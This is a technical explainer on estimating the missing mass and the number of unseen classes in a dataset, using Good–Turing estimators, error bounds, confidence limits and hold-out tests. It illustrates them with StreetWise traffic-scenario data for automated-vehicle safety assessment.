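# Estimating the probability of conditions missing from training data

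## What is estimated: the probability and the number of unseen conditions

The sensor recordings that engineers use to train or test a system almost never contain every kind of situation the system will later meet. Statisticians estimate the probability that the next situation will be of a missing kind, and the number of missing kinds. Both questions go back to the 1940s, the first to wartime codebreaking and the second to a butterfly collection. Researchers now apply the methods to data from cars, wearable sensors and hospitals. The methods use only the dataset itself, and rely mostly on the number of kinds that appear in it only once or twice.

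A developer of automated cars who has recorded thousands of traffic situations must decide whether to record more. Recording takes time and money, but a safety claim based on too few recordings may be wrong. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) divides the question "do we have enough data?" into three possible problems. The dataset may lack whole classes of scenario. It may contain a class but lack much of the variety within it, as when every recorded case of a car braking ahead is gentle. Or it may poorly represent the single activities that make up scenarios, such as braking or changing lane. The paper studies the third problem, while the statistics of unseen kinds are relevant to the first.

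### Terms

An observation is one recorded situation. The developer sorts each observation into exactly one category, called a condition class. The dataset contains n observations, and the frequency count f_r is the number of classes that occur exactly r times in it. A class that occurs once is usually called a singleton, so f_1 is the number of singletons.

Suppose a camera at a junction records ten observations: an empty road five times, a car turning left three times, a cyclist once and a tram once. Then n = 10, f_1 = 2, f_3 = 1 and f_5 = 1. The frequency counts add up to the number of classes in the dataset (2 + 1 + 1 = 4), and multiplying each f_r by r before adding gives n (1×2 + 3×1 + 5×1 = 10). The only count the developer cannot calculate from the dataset is f_0, the number of classes that exist but do not occur in it. Richness, the total number of classes that exist, is the number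 of classes in the dataset plus f_0.

The probability question needs a different quantity. Let p_i be the probability that an observation falls into class i. The missing mass is

M = the sum of p_i over all classes i that are absent from the dataset,

and the sample coverage is 1 − M. Coverage is thus a share of probability, and a dataset can have high coverage while it lacks most of the classes. M also belongs to one particular dataset. If the developer recorded ten more observations at the junction and threw the first ten away, different classes would probably be absent and M would change, whereas the richness of the junction would stay as it was.

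M is the chance that the next observation is of a new class only if the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects the others. Both assumptions are questionable when the data come from a moving car.

### The StreetWise recordings

StreetWise, a project of the Dutch research organisation TNO, collects traffic scenarios from real driving to derive tests for automated vehicles. *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, assessed how complete one part of the StreetWise database was.

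Twenty drivers aged 25 to 60 drove a fixed 46 km route in the Amersfoort region. The route was 55% highway, 40% rural road and 5% urban streets, and takes about 50 minutes in free traffic. They drove in dry weather between 8:30 a.m. and 5 p.m., with adaptive cruise control on about half the time. The car's sensors, including radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), recorded where the other vehicles were.

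Celin reduced each moment to a pattern. He laid a grid over the road around the car, three lanes wide and running from 15 metres behind to 15 metres ahead, and cut each lane into four stretches, so that there are twelve cells, each about long enough for one vehicle. A scene is the set of cells that other vehicles occupy. Speed, weather and vehicle type play no part in it. He allowed at most six occupied cells, on the ground that six vehicles are enough to surround the car completely. Each possible pattern is one condition class, and their number is a matter of counting the ways to choose up to six cells out of twelve:

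1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 + 792 + 924 = 2,510.

The dataset contains 616 of these classes. Nearly all the gaps are in crowded scenes:

| Vehicles around the car | Possible classes | Classes in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 66 | 66 |
| 3 | 220 | 215 |
| 4 | 495 | 252 |
| 5 | 792 | 66 |
| 6 | 924 | 4 |

There are n = 23,412 observations, with f_1 = 163, f_2 = 77 and f_3 = 43. The other 333 classes each occur at least four times and account for 22,966 observations, about 98% of the total.

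Celin assumed that the number of classes is finite, that the records are free of noise, and that the classes appear randomly and independently. If the radar reports a vehicle in an empty cell, the result is quite likely to be an odd pattern that occurs once, which adds to f_1. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a car in the next lane often stays there for a while, so observations close together in time tend to resemble each other. Celin thought the assumption reasonable because nobody can predict the next pattern with certainty, but that uncertainty does not make the observations independent.

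### Most classes missing, little probability missing

Of the 2,510 possible classes, 1,894 are absent from the dataset, or about 75%. A developer who looked only at this figure would conclude that the recording had barely begun. The usual estimate of the missing mass, the Good–Turing estimator, is the share of observations that are singletons:

f_1/n = 163/23,412 ≈ 0.70%.

By this estimate, about seven of the next thousand observations would belong to classes missing from the dataset, assuming the observations are independent and come from the same route under the same conditions.

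The two figures are compatible because the patterns differ enormously in probability. A few hundred patterns account for nearly everything on this road, and the 1,894 absent ones have a combined probability of about 0.70%. On average, each absent pattern would appear once in some 270,000 observations, so the drivers would have to repeat the whole exercise about twelve times before they could expect to see it once. If all 2,510 patterns were equally probable, each would appear about nine times in 23,412 observations, and the dataset would probably lack none of them.

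A dataset can also lack a smaller share of the classes but have a larger missing mass. If there are ten equally probable classes and the dataset contains nine, only 10% of the classes are missing, which is far better than Celin's result, but the missing mass is also 10%, fourteen times the StreetWise estimate. So neither number can replace the other, and a statement that a dataset is "90% complete" means little unless the 90% is defined as a share of the classes or of the probability.

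Celin measures completeness as the number of classes in the dataset divided by the number possible, which gives 24.5%. He also computed a weighted version, which gave 32.4%. It counts a class with up to three vehicles twice as much as a class with four to six, because injury crashes are more likely in free-flowing traffic. Weighting each class by its probability instead would give the sample coverage. An analyst can choose weights for importance, but the probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from the data.

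The 75% figure also needs caution because 2,510 is a combinatorial count, and some of the patterns it includes may never occur on a road. Only four of the 924 patterns with six vehicles appeared. Some of the other 920 may require denser traffic than the route carries, or a third lane where the road has two. The grid has three lanes throughout, but only 55% of the route was multi-lane road in one direction. Other patterns may never occur anywhere. If richness means the number of classes that exist, the counts establish only that it lies between 616 and 2,510 for this grid. Celin's statistical estimates, which use the frequency counts without the list, range from 1,182 to 4,494, which is impossible because it exceeds 2,510. The missing mass does not have this problem, because a pattern that never occurs has probability zero and adds nothing to M, whether or not it is on the list.

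### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Car makers have a specific reason to want such a number. ISO 21448, the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality, includes a clause on evaluating "residual risk due to unknown hazardous scenarios" (ISO, 2022). The draft standard labelled these scenarios "Area 3" (ISO, 2021). Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?*, an introduction for engineers, explains "unknown" as covering scenarios that nobody considered during the design. ISO (2022) defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance of a function. Such hazards can arise when nothing is broken, as when a working camera misreads a road marking in low sun.

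To judge that residual risk, a developer needs some idea of how often the car will run into a situation nobody has examined. The missing mass is only a rough estimate of this, because it includes every class absent from the recordings, whether hazardous or harmless. A class can be absent from the recordings and still be familiar to the designers, as snow would be to the StreetWise team. Most absent classes may also be harmless. For example, six vehicles close around a car in a slow queue are a rare pattern but not a dangerous one.

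A harder case is a condition that the classification cannot express. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, observed that the standard lists factors to start from but gives no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. In their example, a lidar fails to detect objects, and experts may attribute this to reflections, objects that hide one another and objects cut off at the edge of the view, but overlook traffic density. If nobody has recorded traffic density as a feature, the classes don't distinguish between levels of it, and no frequency count will show that anything is missing.

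### Butterflies and codebreaking

The question about number came from Alexander Steven Corbet of the British Museum (Natural History), who had trapped butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another spell of trapping would bring. Ecologists call this the unseen species problem. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) reports that he collected 620 species, of which 118 were represented by a single specimen, 74 by two and 44 by three. The statistician R. A. Fisher worked out an answer from these counts. Corbet stopped taking every specimen of a species once he had 24, so the total number of butterflies he encountered is unknown, and so is the share of singletons. The same defect recurs in engineering data. Corbet also cautioned that in temperate climates a collection from one part of the year is usually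 a poor guide to the other seasons, and the same caution applies to data from twenty drivers in dry daylight.

The question about probability arose at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where Alan Turing was working on the German naval Enigma cipher. I. J. Good later recalled being his main statistical assistant in 1941. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), giving Turing "a very large part of the credit". He described it in terms of animal species, and its other uses included literary vocabulary and chess openings. If a species occurs r times in a sample of n animals, the obvious estimate of its frequency is r/n. Good began by pointing out that this estimate is poor when r is small. When r = 0 it is useless, because it gives every unseen species a probability of zero and implies that the next animal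 cannot be new. Good instead used the "frequency of the frequency", f_r, which is the number of species seen exactly r times, and found that the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately f_1/n. He mostly did not try to estimate the number of unseen species, and he noted that his main results would be practically the same if the number of species were infinite. Celin's ratio, by contrast, requires a finite number of possible classes, because any dataset, however large, would contain a zero share of the classes if their number were infinite.

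## The Good–Turing estimator of the missing mass

The estimate f_1/n uses classes in the dataset to estimate the probability of classes missing from it. Removing observations one at a time shows why this works.

### Leaving one observation out

The junction camera recorded an empty road five times, a left turn three times, a cyclist once and a tram once. If the developer deleted the tram observation, a tram would be a new class relative to the remaining nine observations. If the developer deleted one of the left turns instead, two left turns would remain, so the deleted observation would not belong to a new class. Only the cyclist and the tram belong to classes missing from the other nine observations, so the fraction of such observations is 2/10, which is f_1/n.

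In any dataset, an observation's class is missing from the other n − 1 observations exactly when that class is a singleton. If the observations are i.i.d., each was equally likely to come last, so f_1/n equals, on average, the probability that the nth observation belongs to a class missing from the first n − 1. The developer wants the probability that observation n + 1 belongs to a class missing from the first n, given those n observations. The estimator is slightly too high on average for this purpose, because the nth observation may itself have added a missing class.

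For StreetWise, the estimate of 0.70% is the share of the 23,412 observations whose pattern appears in no other observation. The argument does not depend on how many patterns exist or how probable each one is.

### The bias

The bias of an estimator is the average difference between the estimate and the truth, taken over all the datasets that might have resulted. It is easy to calculate here. A class of probability p is absent from n independent observations with probability (1 − p)^n, and when it is absent it adds p to the missing mass. Adding over all classes gives the expected missing mass:

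E[M] = the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

A class is a singleton when one observation belongs to it and the other n − 1 do not. That one observation can be any of the n, so the probability is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding over all classes gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

E[f_1/n] = the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1).

The two sums differ only in the exponent. Subtracting one from the other leaves

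bias = the sum of p_i²(1 − p_i)^(n−1).

No term of the bias is negative, and with two or more classes the bias is positive. It is also at most 1/n. Since np(1 − p)^(n−1) is a probability, p(1 − p)^(n−1) is at most 1/n. Each term of the bias is therefore at most p_i/n, and these bounds add up to 1/n because the p_i add up to 1.

For StreetWise, 1/n is about 0.004 percentage points, and the real bias is probably far smaller. A good approximation is 2f_2/n² = 2 × 77/23,412², or about 0.00003 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses −2f_2/n² to estimate the change in the missing mass with each further observation. In its simulations with a uniform and a geometric distribution, the Good–Turing estimate stayed close to the true missing mass as the sample grew.

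### Classes that occur r times

Good's objection to dividing a class's count by n was that the absent classes get a probability of zero. The shares of the classes in the dataset already add up to 1, so the method must give too much to some of them, and the rarest suffer the largest distortion relative to their size. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the average share of a class of probability p, among datasets that contain it, as

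p/(1 − (1 − p)^n).

A pattern with a probability of one in 270,000, the average for the absent StreetWise patterns, had about an 8% chance of appearing among the 23,412 observations. If it had appeared, its share of the observations would have averaged about twelve times its true probability.

Leaving one observation out also shows how to correct the shares. A deleted observation belongs to a class that occurs r times in the rest exactly when its class occurs r + 1 times in the full dataset. There are f_(r+1) such classes, and they contain (r + 1)f_(r+1) observations. So the total probability of all classes that occur r times is approximately

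(r + 1)f_(r+1)/n.

With r = 0 this is f_1/n again. For StreetWise the rule gives:

| Occurrences in the dataset | Classes | Total probability by count/n | Total probability by Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0% | 0.696% |
| 1 | 163 | 0.696% | 0.658% |
| 2 | 77 | 0.658% | 0.551% |
| 3 or more | 376 | 98.646% | 98.095% |

Both columns add up to 100%. The Good–Turing rule gives each group the share of the group above it, so the absent classes get the singletons' share, the singletons get the share of the classes that occur twice, and so on. The rule therefore treats a pattern that occurs once as if it had occurred 0.94 times, and a pattern that occurs twice as if it had occurred 1.68 times.

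The rule fails for common classes. At the junction, the empty road occurs five times and no class occurs six times, so f_6 = 0 and the rule gives the empty road a probability of zero. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) points out that users therefore have to choose a threshold, apply the rule to counts below it and use count/n above it. The paper instead proposes estimating the whole distribution by nonparametric maximum likelihood. Estimating only the missing mass doesn't require a threshold, because f_1 counts only the classes seen once.

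### How large the error is

An estimate with negligible bias can still be inaccurate, because a single dataset may easily contain more or fewer singletons than average. Statisticians usually measure the total error by the mean squared error, which is the average of (f_1/n − M)² over all possible datasets. Its square root is in the same units as the estimate.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large n the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimator is approximately

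(1/n) × E[2f_2/n + (f_1/n)(1 − f_1/n)].

They then asked how large this can be for the least favourable distribution. The part containing f_1 is at most 0.25, and the part containing f_2 is on average at most about 0.368, so the total is at most 0.618/n. A distribution with about 1.17n equally probable classes reaches 0.608/n, so the worst case lies between that and 0.618/n.

They also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n. If one class has a probability of at least one half, and there are so many other classes that n observations include only a tiny fraction of them, then nearly all the probability outside the common class is missing from the dataset. Estimating the missing mass then amounts to estimating the probability that a biased coin lands tails. Statisticians already knew that the best possible worst-case error for such a coin is 0.25/n.

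Later work almost closed the gap. Acharya, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass*, put Good–Turing's worst-case mean squared error at 0.608/n and raised the lower bound for all estimators to 0.570/n. They reached 0.570/n with a different estimator, but only for distributions in which all classes are equally probable. That estimator uses the number of distinct classes in the sample to estimate how many classes exist, and takes the share of classes absent from the sample as the missing mass. They suspect that some estimator beats Good–Turing in general, but their lower bound means it could cut the worst-case error by only about 6%. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, noted that the 2018 paper had omitted the proof of the 0.608/n result and supplied a rigorous one.

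For StreetWise, the square root of 0.608/23,412 is 0.0051, or about 0.5 percentage points, which is a large margin for an estimate of 0.7%. However, the worst case would require a road with about 27,000 equally probable patterns, and about 43% of the probability would then be missing from the dataset. Celin's grid allows only 2,510 patterns.

Skorski also worked out the worst case when the number of classes is limited. With 2,510 classes and 23,412 observations, his formula replaces 0.608 with about 0.089, and the error falls to 0.19 percentage points. This worst case is still unlikely for a road, since a single pattern would have about 82% of the probability and the others would share the rest equally. With the actual counts, f_1 = 163 and f_2 = 77, the formula of Rajaraman and colleagues gives an error of about 0.08 percentage points, or 11% of the estimate.

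Of the three figures, 0.08 is the most relevant, but it is itself an estimate. It assumes independent observations, and successive traffic scenes resemble each other, so the real error is probably larger. The 0.08 is also a typical error rather than a confidence limit, which requires a separate argument.

In a small dataset, the error can be larger than the estimate. With ten observations, the worst-case constant corresponds to an error of roughly 25 percentage points. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) considers when to stop rerunning a clustering algorithm from random starting points. It warns that a rule based on f_1/n alone may stop too early when there have been few runs. A developer who stops recording as soon as f_1/n looks low enough takes the same risk.

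### Removing the bias

The subtraction that gave the bias can be carried further. For a single class,

p(1 − p)^n = p(1 − p)^(n−1) − p²(1 − p)^(n−1).

Added over all classes, the left side is the expected missing mass, the next expression is E[f_1]/n, and the last is the bias. Lee and Böhme split the bias in the same way:

p²(1 − p)^(n−1) = p²(1 − p)^(n−2) − p³(1 − p)^(n−2).

The sum of p²(1 − p)^(n−2) is E[f_2] divided by the number of pairs among n observations. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r observations out of n. Repeating the step until no factor of (1 − p) remains gives

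E[M] = E[f_1]/C(n,1) − E[f_2]/C(n,2) + E[f_3]/C(n,3) − …,

with the signs alternating up to f_n and a remainder equal, apart from its sign, to the sum of p_i^(n+1).

The remainder shrinks exponentially as n grows. If the most common StreetWise pattern had a probability of 0.9, the remainder would be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The expected frequency counts therefore determine the expected missing mass almost completely, even if the number of classes and their probabilities are unknown. This result is about averages, but a developer has the counts from only one dataset, so Lee and Böhme turned the series into an estimator by replacing the expected counts with the observed ones.

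The new estimator has almost no bias, but it is hardly more accurate than Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme tested both on 100 equally probable classes with 100 observations. The Good–Turing bias was 0.0037 and the new estimator's was practically zero, yet both had a mean squared error of about 0.00235. Almost all of the Good–Turing error was variance, and the new estimator had slightly more variance.

Lee and Böhme call the series estimator's variance too high to be practical, a claim that seems stronger than this test supports. The problem could arise when a single class dominates. If all of 100 observations belong to one class, then f_100 = 1 and every other count is zero, so the last term of the series gives an estimated missing mass of −100%, whereas Good–Turing gives zero. For StreetWise, the choice between the two estimators makes no practical difference, because the f_2 term lowers the estimate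 by only 0.00003 percentage points.

### Searching for a better estimator

Lowering the error requires reducing the variance. Lee and Böhme start from the fact that the rewriting step is optional. One can apply it to only some terms, to half of a term, or in reverse without changing the expected value. Substituting the observed counts into each version of the expected missing mass gives a different estimator, and these estimators differ in variance. Some also use the frequency counts from only the first part of the dataset.

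Lee and Böhme search this large family with a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a set of candidate formulas and keeps the best ones. It scores each formula by its estimated mean squared error. Calculating this score requires the true distribution, which is unknown, so the program builds a substitute from the sample. It uses Good–Turing probabilities for the rare classes in the sample, estimates how many classes are absent, and divides f_1/n equally among the absent classes. Lee and Böhme acknowledge that the search therefore relies on the estimator it is meant to improve.

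They tested the method on six kinds of distribution. One was uniform, and in another half of the classes were three times as probable as the other half. Two were Zipf distributions, in which probability falls with a class's rank, and the program drew the remaining two at random from Dirichlet distributions. For each kind they drew 100 samples at every sample size and compared the formula from the search with f_1/n. Averaged over the six kinds, the results were:

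| Classes | Observations | Runs in which the search gave a lower error | Mean squared error relative to Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 89% | 76% |
| 100 | 100 | 93% | 79% |
| 100 | 200 | 93% | 87% |
| 200 | 100 | 89% | 80% |
| 200 | 200 | 90% | 86% |
| 200 | 400 | 92% | 92% |

The paper's main claim is a lower error than Good–Turing's in over 93% of runs when there are at least as many observations as classes, with a mean squared error roughly 80% as large. The results for 100 classes roughly match this, and those for 200 classes are a little less favourable. Reducing the mean squared error to 80% reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

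The gains varied on real data. Lee and Böhme drew 50 people at random from Australian population figures for 104 regions, where the true missing mass was 0.476. The middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.322 to 0.638 for Good–Turing and from 0.409 to 0.565 for the search. For the speaking characters in Shakespeare's plays, the search's mean squared error was 71% of Good–Turing's at 100 observations but 98% at 500.

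The advantage thus tends to shrink as data accumulate, which matters for a recording like StreetWise, with about nine observations per possible pattern. When Lee and Böhme applied formulas found with 100 observations of 100 classes to 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was only 1% to 5% below Good–Turing's, though they did not run a new search at that ratio. The search therefore looks most useful early in a recording campaign, when observations are few and expensive.

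It also produces a formula for only one distribution. When Lee and Böhme applied a formula found on data from a strongly skewed Zipf distribution to uniform data, the formula's variance rose sharply.

### Smoothing and Bayesian estimates

An older remedy for the zeros is to add one to the count of every possible class before calculating the shares. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, shows that this add-one estimator, which goes back to Laplace, is optimal in a certain sense for estimating a whole distribution over a finite list of classes. It can still give a poor estimate of the missing mass. With Celin's list, each of the 1,894 absent patterns gets a count of one, and their total probability becomes 1,894/(23,412 + 2,510) = 7.3%, ten times the Good–Turing figure of 0.70%. Adding 0.087 instead of one would reproduce the Good–Turing figure, but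 someone has to choose that number.

In Bayesian terms, the added count expresses a prior belief about how evenly probability is spread over the classes. Other priors don't require a list of classes and allow infinitely many. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) uses one of these in a proof about relative error. Under that prior, the average missing mass, given the data, is α times the number of classes in the dataset divided by n, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the distribution has more rare classes. For the 616 StreetWise patterns, α = 0.26 gives about 0.7% and α = 0.5 gives 1.3%. An analyst can estimate α from the frequency counts, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how well the assumed family of distributions fits conditions on the road, whereas f_1/n does not assume such a family.

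## Upper confidence limits on the missing mass

To support a safety claim, we need a limit that the missing mass is unlikely to exceed. The Good–Turing estimate f_1/n is too low for this purpose, because the true value is often higher. The problem is worst when f_1 = 0. Suppose the junction camera recorded 100 observations, 60 of an empty road and 40 of a car turning left. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero. But if one situation in a hundred involves a tram, 100 independent observations have a 37% chance of containing no tram, and the missing mass is then at least 1%. The estimated typical error is also zero, because its formula depends on f_1 and f_2, which are both zero here.

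Doctors have the same difficulty with complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Medical authors later recommended reporting an upper confidence limit instead of zero.

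A 95% upper confidence limit is a number U, calculated from the data using a rule that gives M ≤ U in at least 95% of the datasets that might have resulted. The remaining share, at most 5%, is the failure probability δ. Such a limit holds only if the observations are i.i.d. and the developer fixed the classes without looking at the data. For StreetWise, a limit would therefore apply only to Celin's grid and route, and would not be a limit on accidents.

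### Limits calculated from the singletons

In 2000, McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ f_1/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

The constant 2√2 + √3 is about 4.56. The result is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any number of classes with any probabilities.

The proof covers three ways f_1/n can be too low. Common classes, those with a probability above 1/n, may be absent by chance. The rarer classes may have more of their probability missing than usual. The dataset may also contain fewer singletons than average. McAllester and Schapire gave each of these a third of the failure probability δ, which is why the formula contains ln(3/δ). For the rarer classes and the singletons, they used the fact that replacing one observation changes either quantity by at most 2/n, which makes it unlikely to be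 far from its average. The common classes needed a separate argument, because replacing the only observation of a common class can change the missing mass a lot.

For StreetWise, with n = 23,412 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 6.0 percentage points. The 95% limit is therefore

0.70% + 6.03% = 6.73%,

almost ten times the estimate. The added term doesn't depend on f_1, so the limit would still be 6.0% if the dataset had no singletons at all.

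The term is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 85 trillion observations, or 3.6 billion repeats of the StreetWise recording.

McAllester and Schapire also proved a two-sided bound, which limits how far the estimate can be from the truth in either direction. It contains an extra logarithm of n, and for StreetWise it allows an error of 55 percentage points. Rajaraman and colleagues quote this version, and a developer who took the formula from their paper would get a far higher limit than necessary.

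### Sharper bounds

McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, removed the need to treat common and rare classes separately. Because the number of observations is fixed, the absence of one class makes the absence of another slightly less likely. This "negative association" lets one bound the missing mass as if classes were absent independently. The terms of the resulting sum differ greatly in size, and McAllester and Ortiz point out that the standard inequalities cannot handle such a sum, so they derived new ones.

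Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, restate the result with its constants, because they use the missing mass to study false statements by language models. The probability that M exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−nε²). Berend and Kontorovich (2013) proved the same bound and a stronger one, e^(−1.92nε²), for the probability that M is below its average by ε or more. A safety claim needs only the former. Combining it with a bound on the number of singletons, and giving each half of δ, yields

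M ≤ f_1/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(2/δ)/n).

The added term for StreetWise is now 3.0 percentage points, and the limit is 3.7%. Reaching one in a million would still take about 22 trillion observations.

Both limits are high because they have to hold even for the least favourable distribution. If the Good–Turing error for StreetWise were roughly normal, with the typical size of 0.08 percentage points estimated from f_1 and f_2, the 95% limit would be about 0.82%. But this calculation is not guaranteed to give a valid limit, and for the camera with two classes it would give a limit of zero.

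Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, bound how far the missing mass M can rise above its average. Their bound depends on the expected number of classes that occur at least twice. It is tighter when a few classes have nearly all the probability, because M then varies little from one dataset to the next. If the number of classes is finite, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

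StreetWise has 453 patterns that occur at least twice. Replacing the unknown expected counts in the inequalities of Ben-Hamou and colleagues with the observed counts gives a limit of about 1.4%. This is less than half the 3.7%, though the substitution adds an uncertainty that the 95% confidence level does not cover. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also derive intervals that use only observed quantities, for recordings with a fixed duration and a random number of observations, which is how engineers often plan a driving campaign.

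A valid 95% upper limit cannot be below about 3/n in every case. Suppose all n observations belong to one class. A second class with probability just under 3/n would be absent from slightly more than 5% of datasets, and each of those would look exactly like the developer's. If the limit for such a dataset were below the second class's probability, it would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time. With 23,412 observations, 3/n is 0.013%, while the square-root formulas add 3.0 or 6.0 percentage points.

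### Testing the catalogue on fresh observations

A developer who can record more data does not need these theorems. The alternative is a hold-out test:

1. Freeze the catalogue, which is the list of classes in the dataset.
2. Record m fresh independent observations from the same distribution.
3. Count the observations, x, whose class is not in the catalogue.
4. Calculate an exact binomial limit from x and m.

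Once the catalogue is frozen, its missing mass is a fixed number, and each fresh observation is like the toss of a coin that lands "new" with probability M. The 95% limit is the value of U at which x or fewer new observations would have a probability of exactly 5%. If x = 0, this means

(1 − U)^m = 0.05.

The solution is approximately U = 3/m, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With one new observation the limit is about 4.7/m, with two 6.3/m, and with five 10.5/m.

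The hold-out limit shrinks much faster than the limits calculated from f_1/n:

| Observations | Added to f_1/n by McAllester and Schapire | Added to f_1/n by the sharper bound | Hold-out limit if no class is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 15% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.0030% |
| 10 million | 0.29% | 0.15% | 0.00003% |

A hold-out test needs about three million fresh observations, none showing a new condition, to give an upper limit of one in a million, whereas the sharper bound needs 22 trillion observations to reduce its added term to one in a million. But this comparison overstates the hold-out's advantage because it leaves out the observations used to build the catalogue and assumes the test finds nothing new.

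The StreetWise catalogue of 616 patterns would probably fail such a test. If its missing mass is 0.70%, then 1,000 fresh observations would include about seven new ones on average, with about a one in a thousand chance of none. Seven new observations would give a limit of 1.3%. If the team recorded another 23,412 observations and found 163 new ones, the limit would be 0.79%. This is well below the 3.7% from the sharper bound, but it would require twice as much recording. A larger hold-out would only bring the limit closer to 0.70%. To get below that, the team would have to add classes to the catalogue.

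The developer can add the new classes to the catalogue once the test is over. The limit remains valid for the enlarged catalogue, because adding classes can only reduce the missing mass, but it doesn't improve. Observations from the new classes still count in x, and a developer who adds those classes and then reports "none new" has no valid limit. Showing that the enlarged catalogue is better requires a fresh set of observations.

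A catalogue is also unlikely to pass unless its missing mass is well below the target. If the missing mass is exactly one in a million, three million fresh observations have only a 5% chance of including nothing new. If it is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to demonstrate one in a million must therefore either build a catalogue whose missing mass is several times smaller or plan a larger test that tolerates a few new observations. A test that allows two, for example, needs 6.3 million observations instead of three million.

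Repeating the test until it succeeds invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the true missing mass is 0.30% and the developer tests the same catalogue on 1,000 fresh observations each time. Each test has about a 5% chance of finding nothing new, so the chance of at least one success in 14 tests is slightly over half. The developer therefore has to choose m and the number of tests in advance.

The fresh observations must also be independent, so they cannot come from the next few seconds of the same drive. The people or software classifying them must use the original class definitions, because forcing an odd scene into a familiar class hides the missing conditions the test is meant to detect. Recording the hold-out in a later month also introduces changes in the conditions themselves, which the binomial calculation does not model.

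Leaving out one observation at a time gives n such tests, but they are not independent because they share almost all their data. If a class occurs twice, each of its observations prevents the other from counting as new. According to the error formula of Rajaraman and colleagues, this dependence roughly doubles the variance for StreetWise. Putting f_1 and n into the binomial formula, which assumes independence, gives StreetWise a limit of 0.79%, which would therefore be too low.

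### Limits on individual missing classes

A missing mass of 0.70% could be one fairly common pattern or a thousand very rare ones. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know whether the dataset lacks anything common. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, bounds the probability of the most likely absent class rather than the total probability of all absent classes.

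His example is a New Zealand cancer report that distinguished 75 types. Among Māori women and girls under 30 there were 58 new cases in one year, of 37 types. The other 38 types are clearly not impossible in this group. The rule of three would give about 3/58, or 5.2%, for one type chosen in advance. It fails for all the absent types together, because each is another chance for the limit to be wrong. The usual correction divides δ by the number of classes K, which gives

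ln(K/δ)/n.

With K = 75 this is 12.6%. The corrected limit grows with K, and one cannot calculate it at all if K is unknown.

Painsky's limit does not involve K. He raises the probability of each absent class to a power r, adds the results and takes the r-th root. This can never be smaller than the largest of the probabilities, so a limit on it is also a limit on the largest. He then applies Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with a probability of at most δ. The average depends on the unknown distribution, but it has a maximum over all distributions, and Painsky uses that maximum. The result is

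U = [q^(r−1) × (1 − q)^n / δ]^(1/r), with q = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + n),

where one chooses the r that makes U smallest. For the 58 cancer cases this gives about 8.9% instead of 12.6%.

The gain grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 observations, Painsky's limit is 0.78% for any number of classes, while the corrected rule of three gives 1.29% for 20,000 classes. For StreetWise, his formula gives 0.046%, or about one in 2,200. The corrected rule gives the same limit for Celin's 2,510 possible patterns, so the gain here is negligible. With a million possible patterns, the corrected rule would give 0.072%, and the gain would be considerable. Painsky also has a numerical method for a known K, which shortens the interval further when K is small.

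He compared the limits on simulated data and on samples of English words, skin bacteria and American surnames. His limits were lower than those from the corrected rule of three in all three real datasets, usually by more when the sample was small. For the least favourable distribution, his limit was almost identical to the best constant limit that could be set by someone who knew the distribution. Other formulas that use only n and δ therefore can't improve on his by much.

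The individual limit barely constrains the total probability of the absent patterns. Multiplying 0.046% by the 1,894 patterns gives 86%, which is too high to be a useful limit on the missing mass. Setting r = 1 turns Painsky's sum into the missing mass, but the formula then gives a limit of 1/δ, or 2,000%. However, if the missing mass is as high as the estimated 0.70% and no absent pattern exceeds 0.046%, at least 16 patterns must contribute to it.

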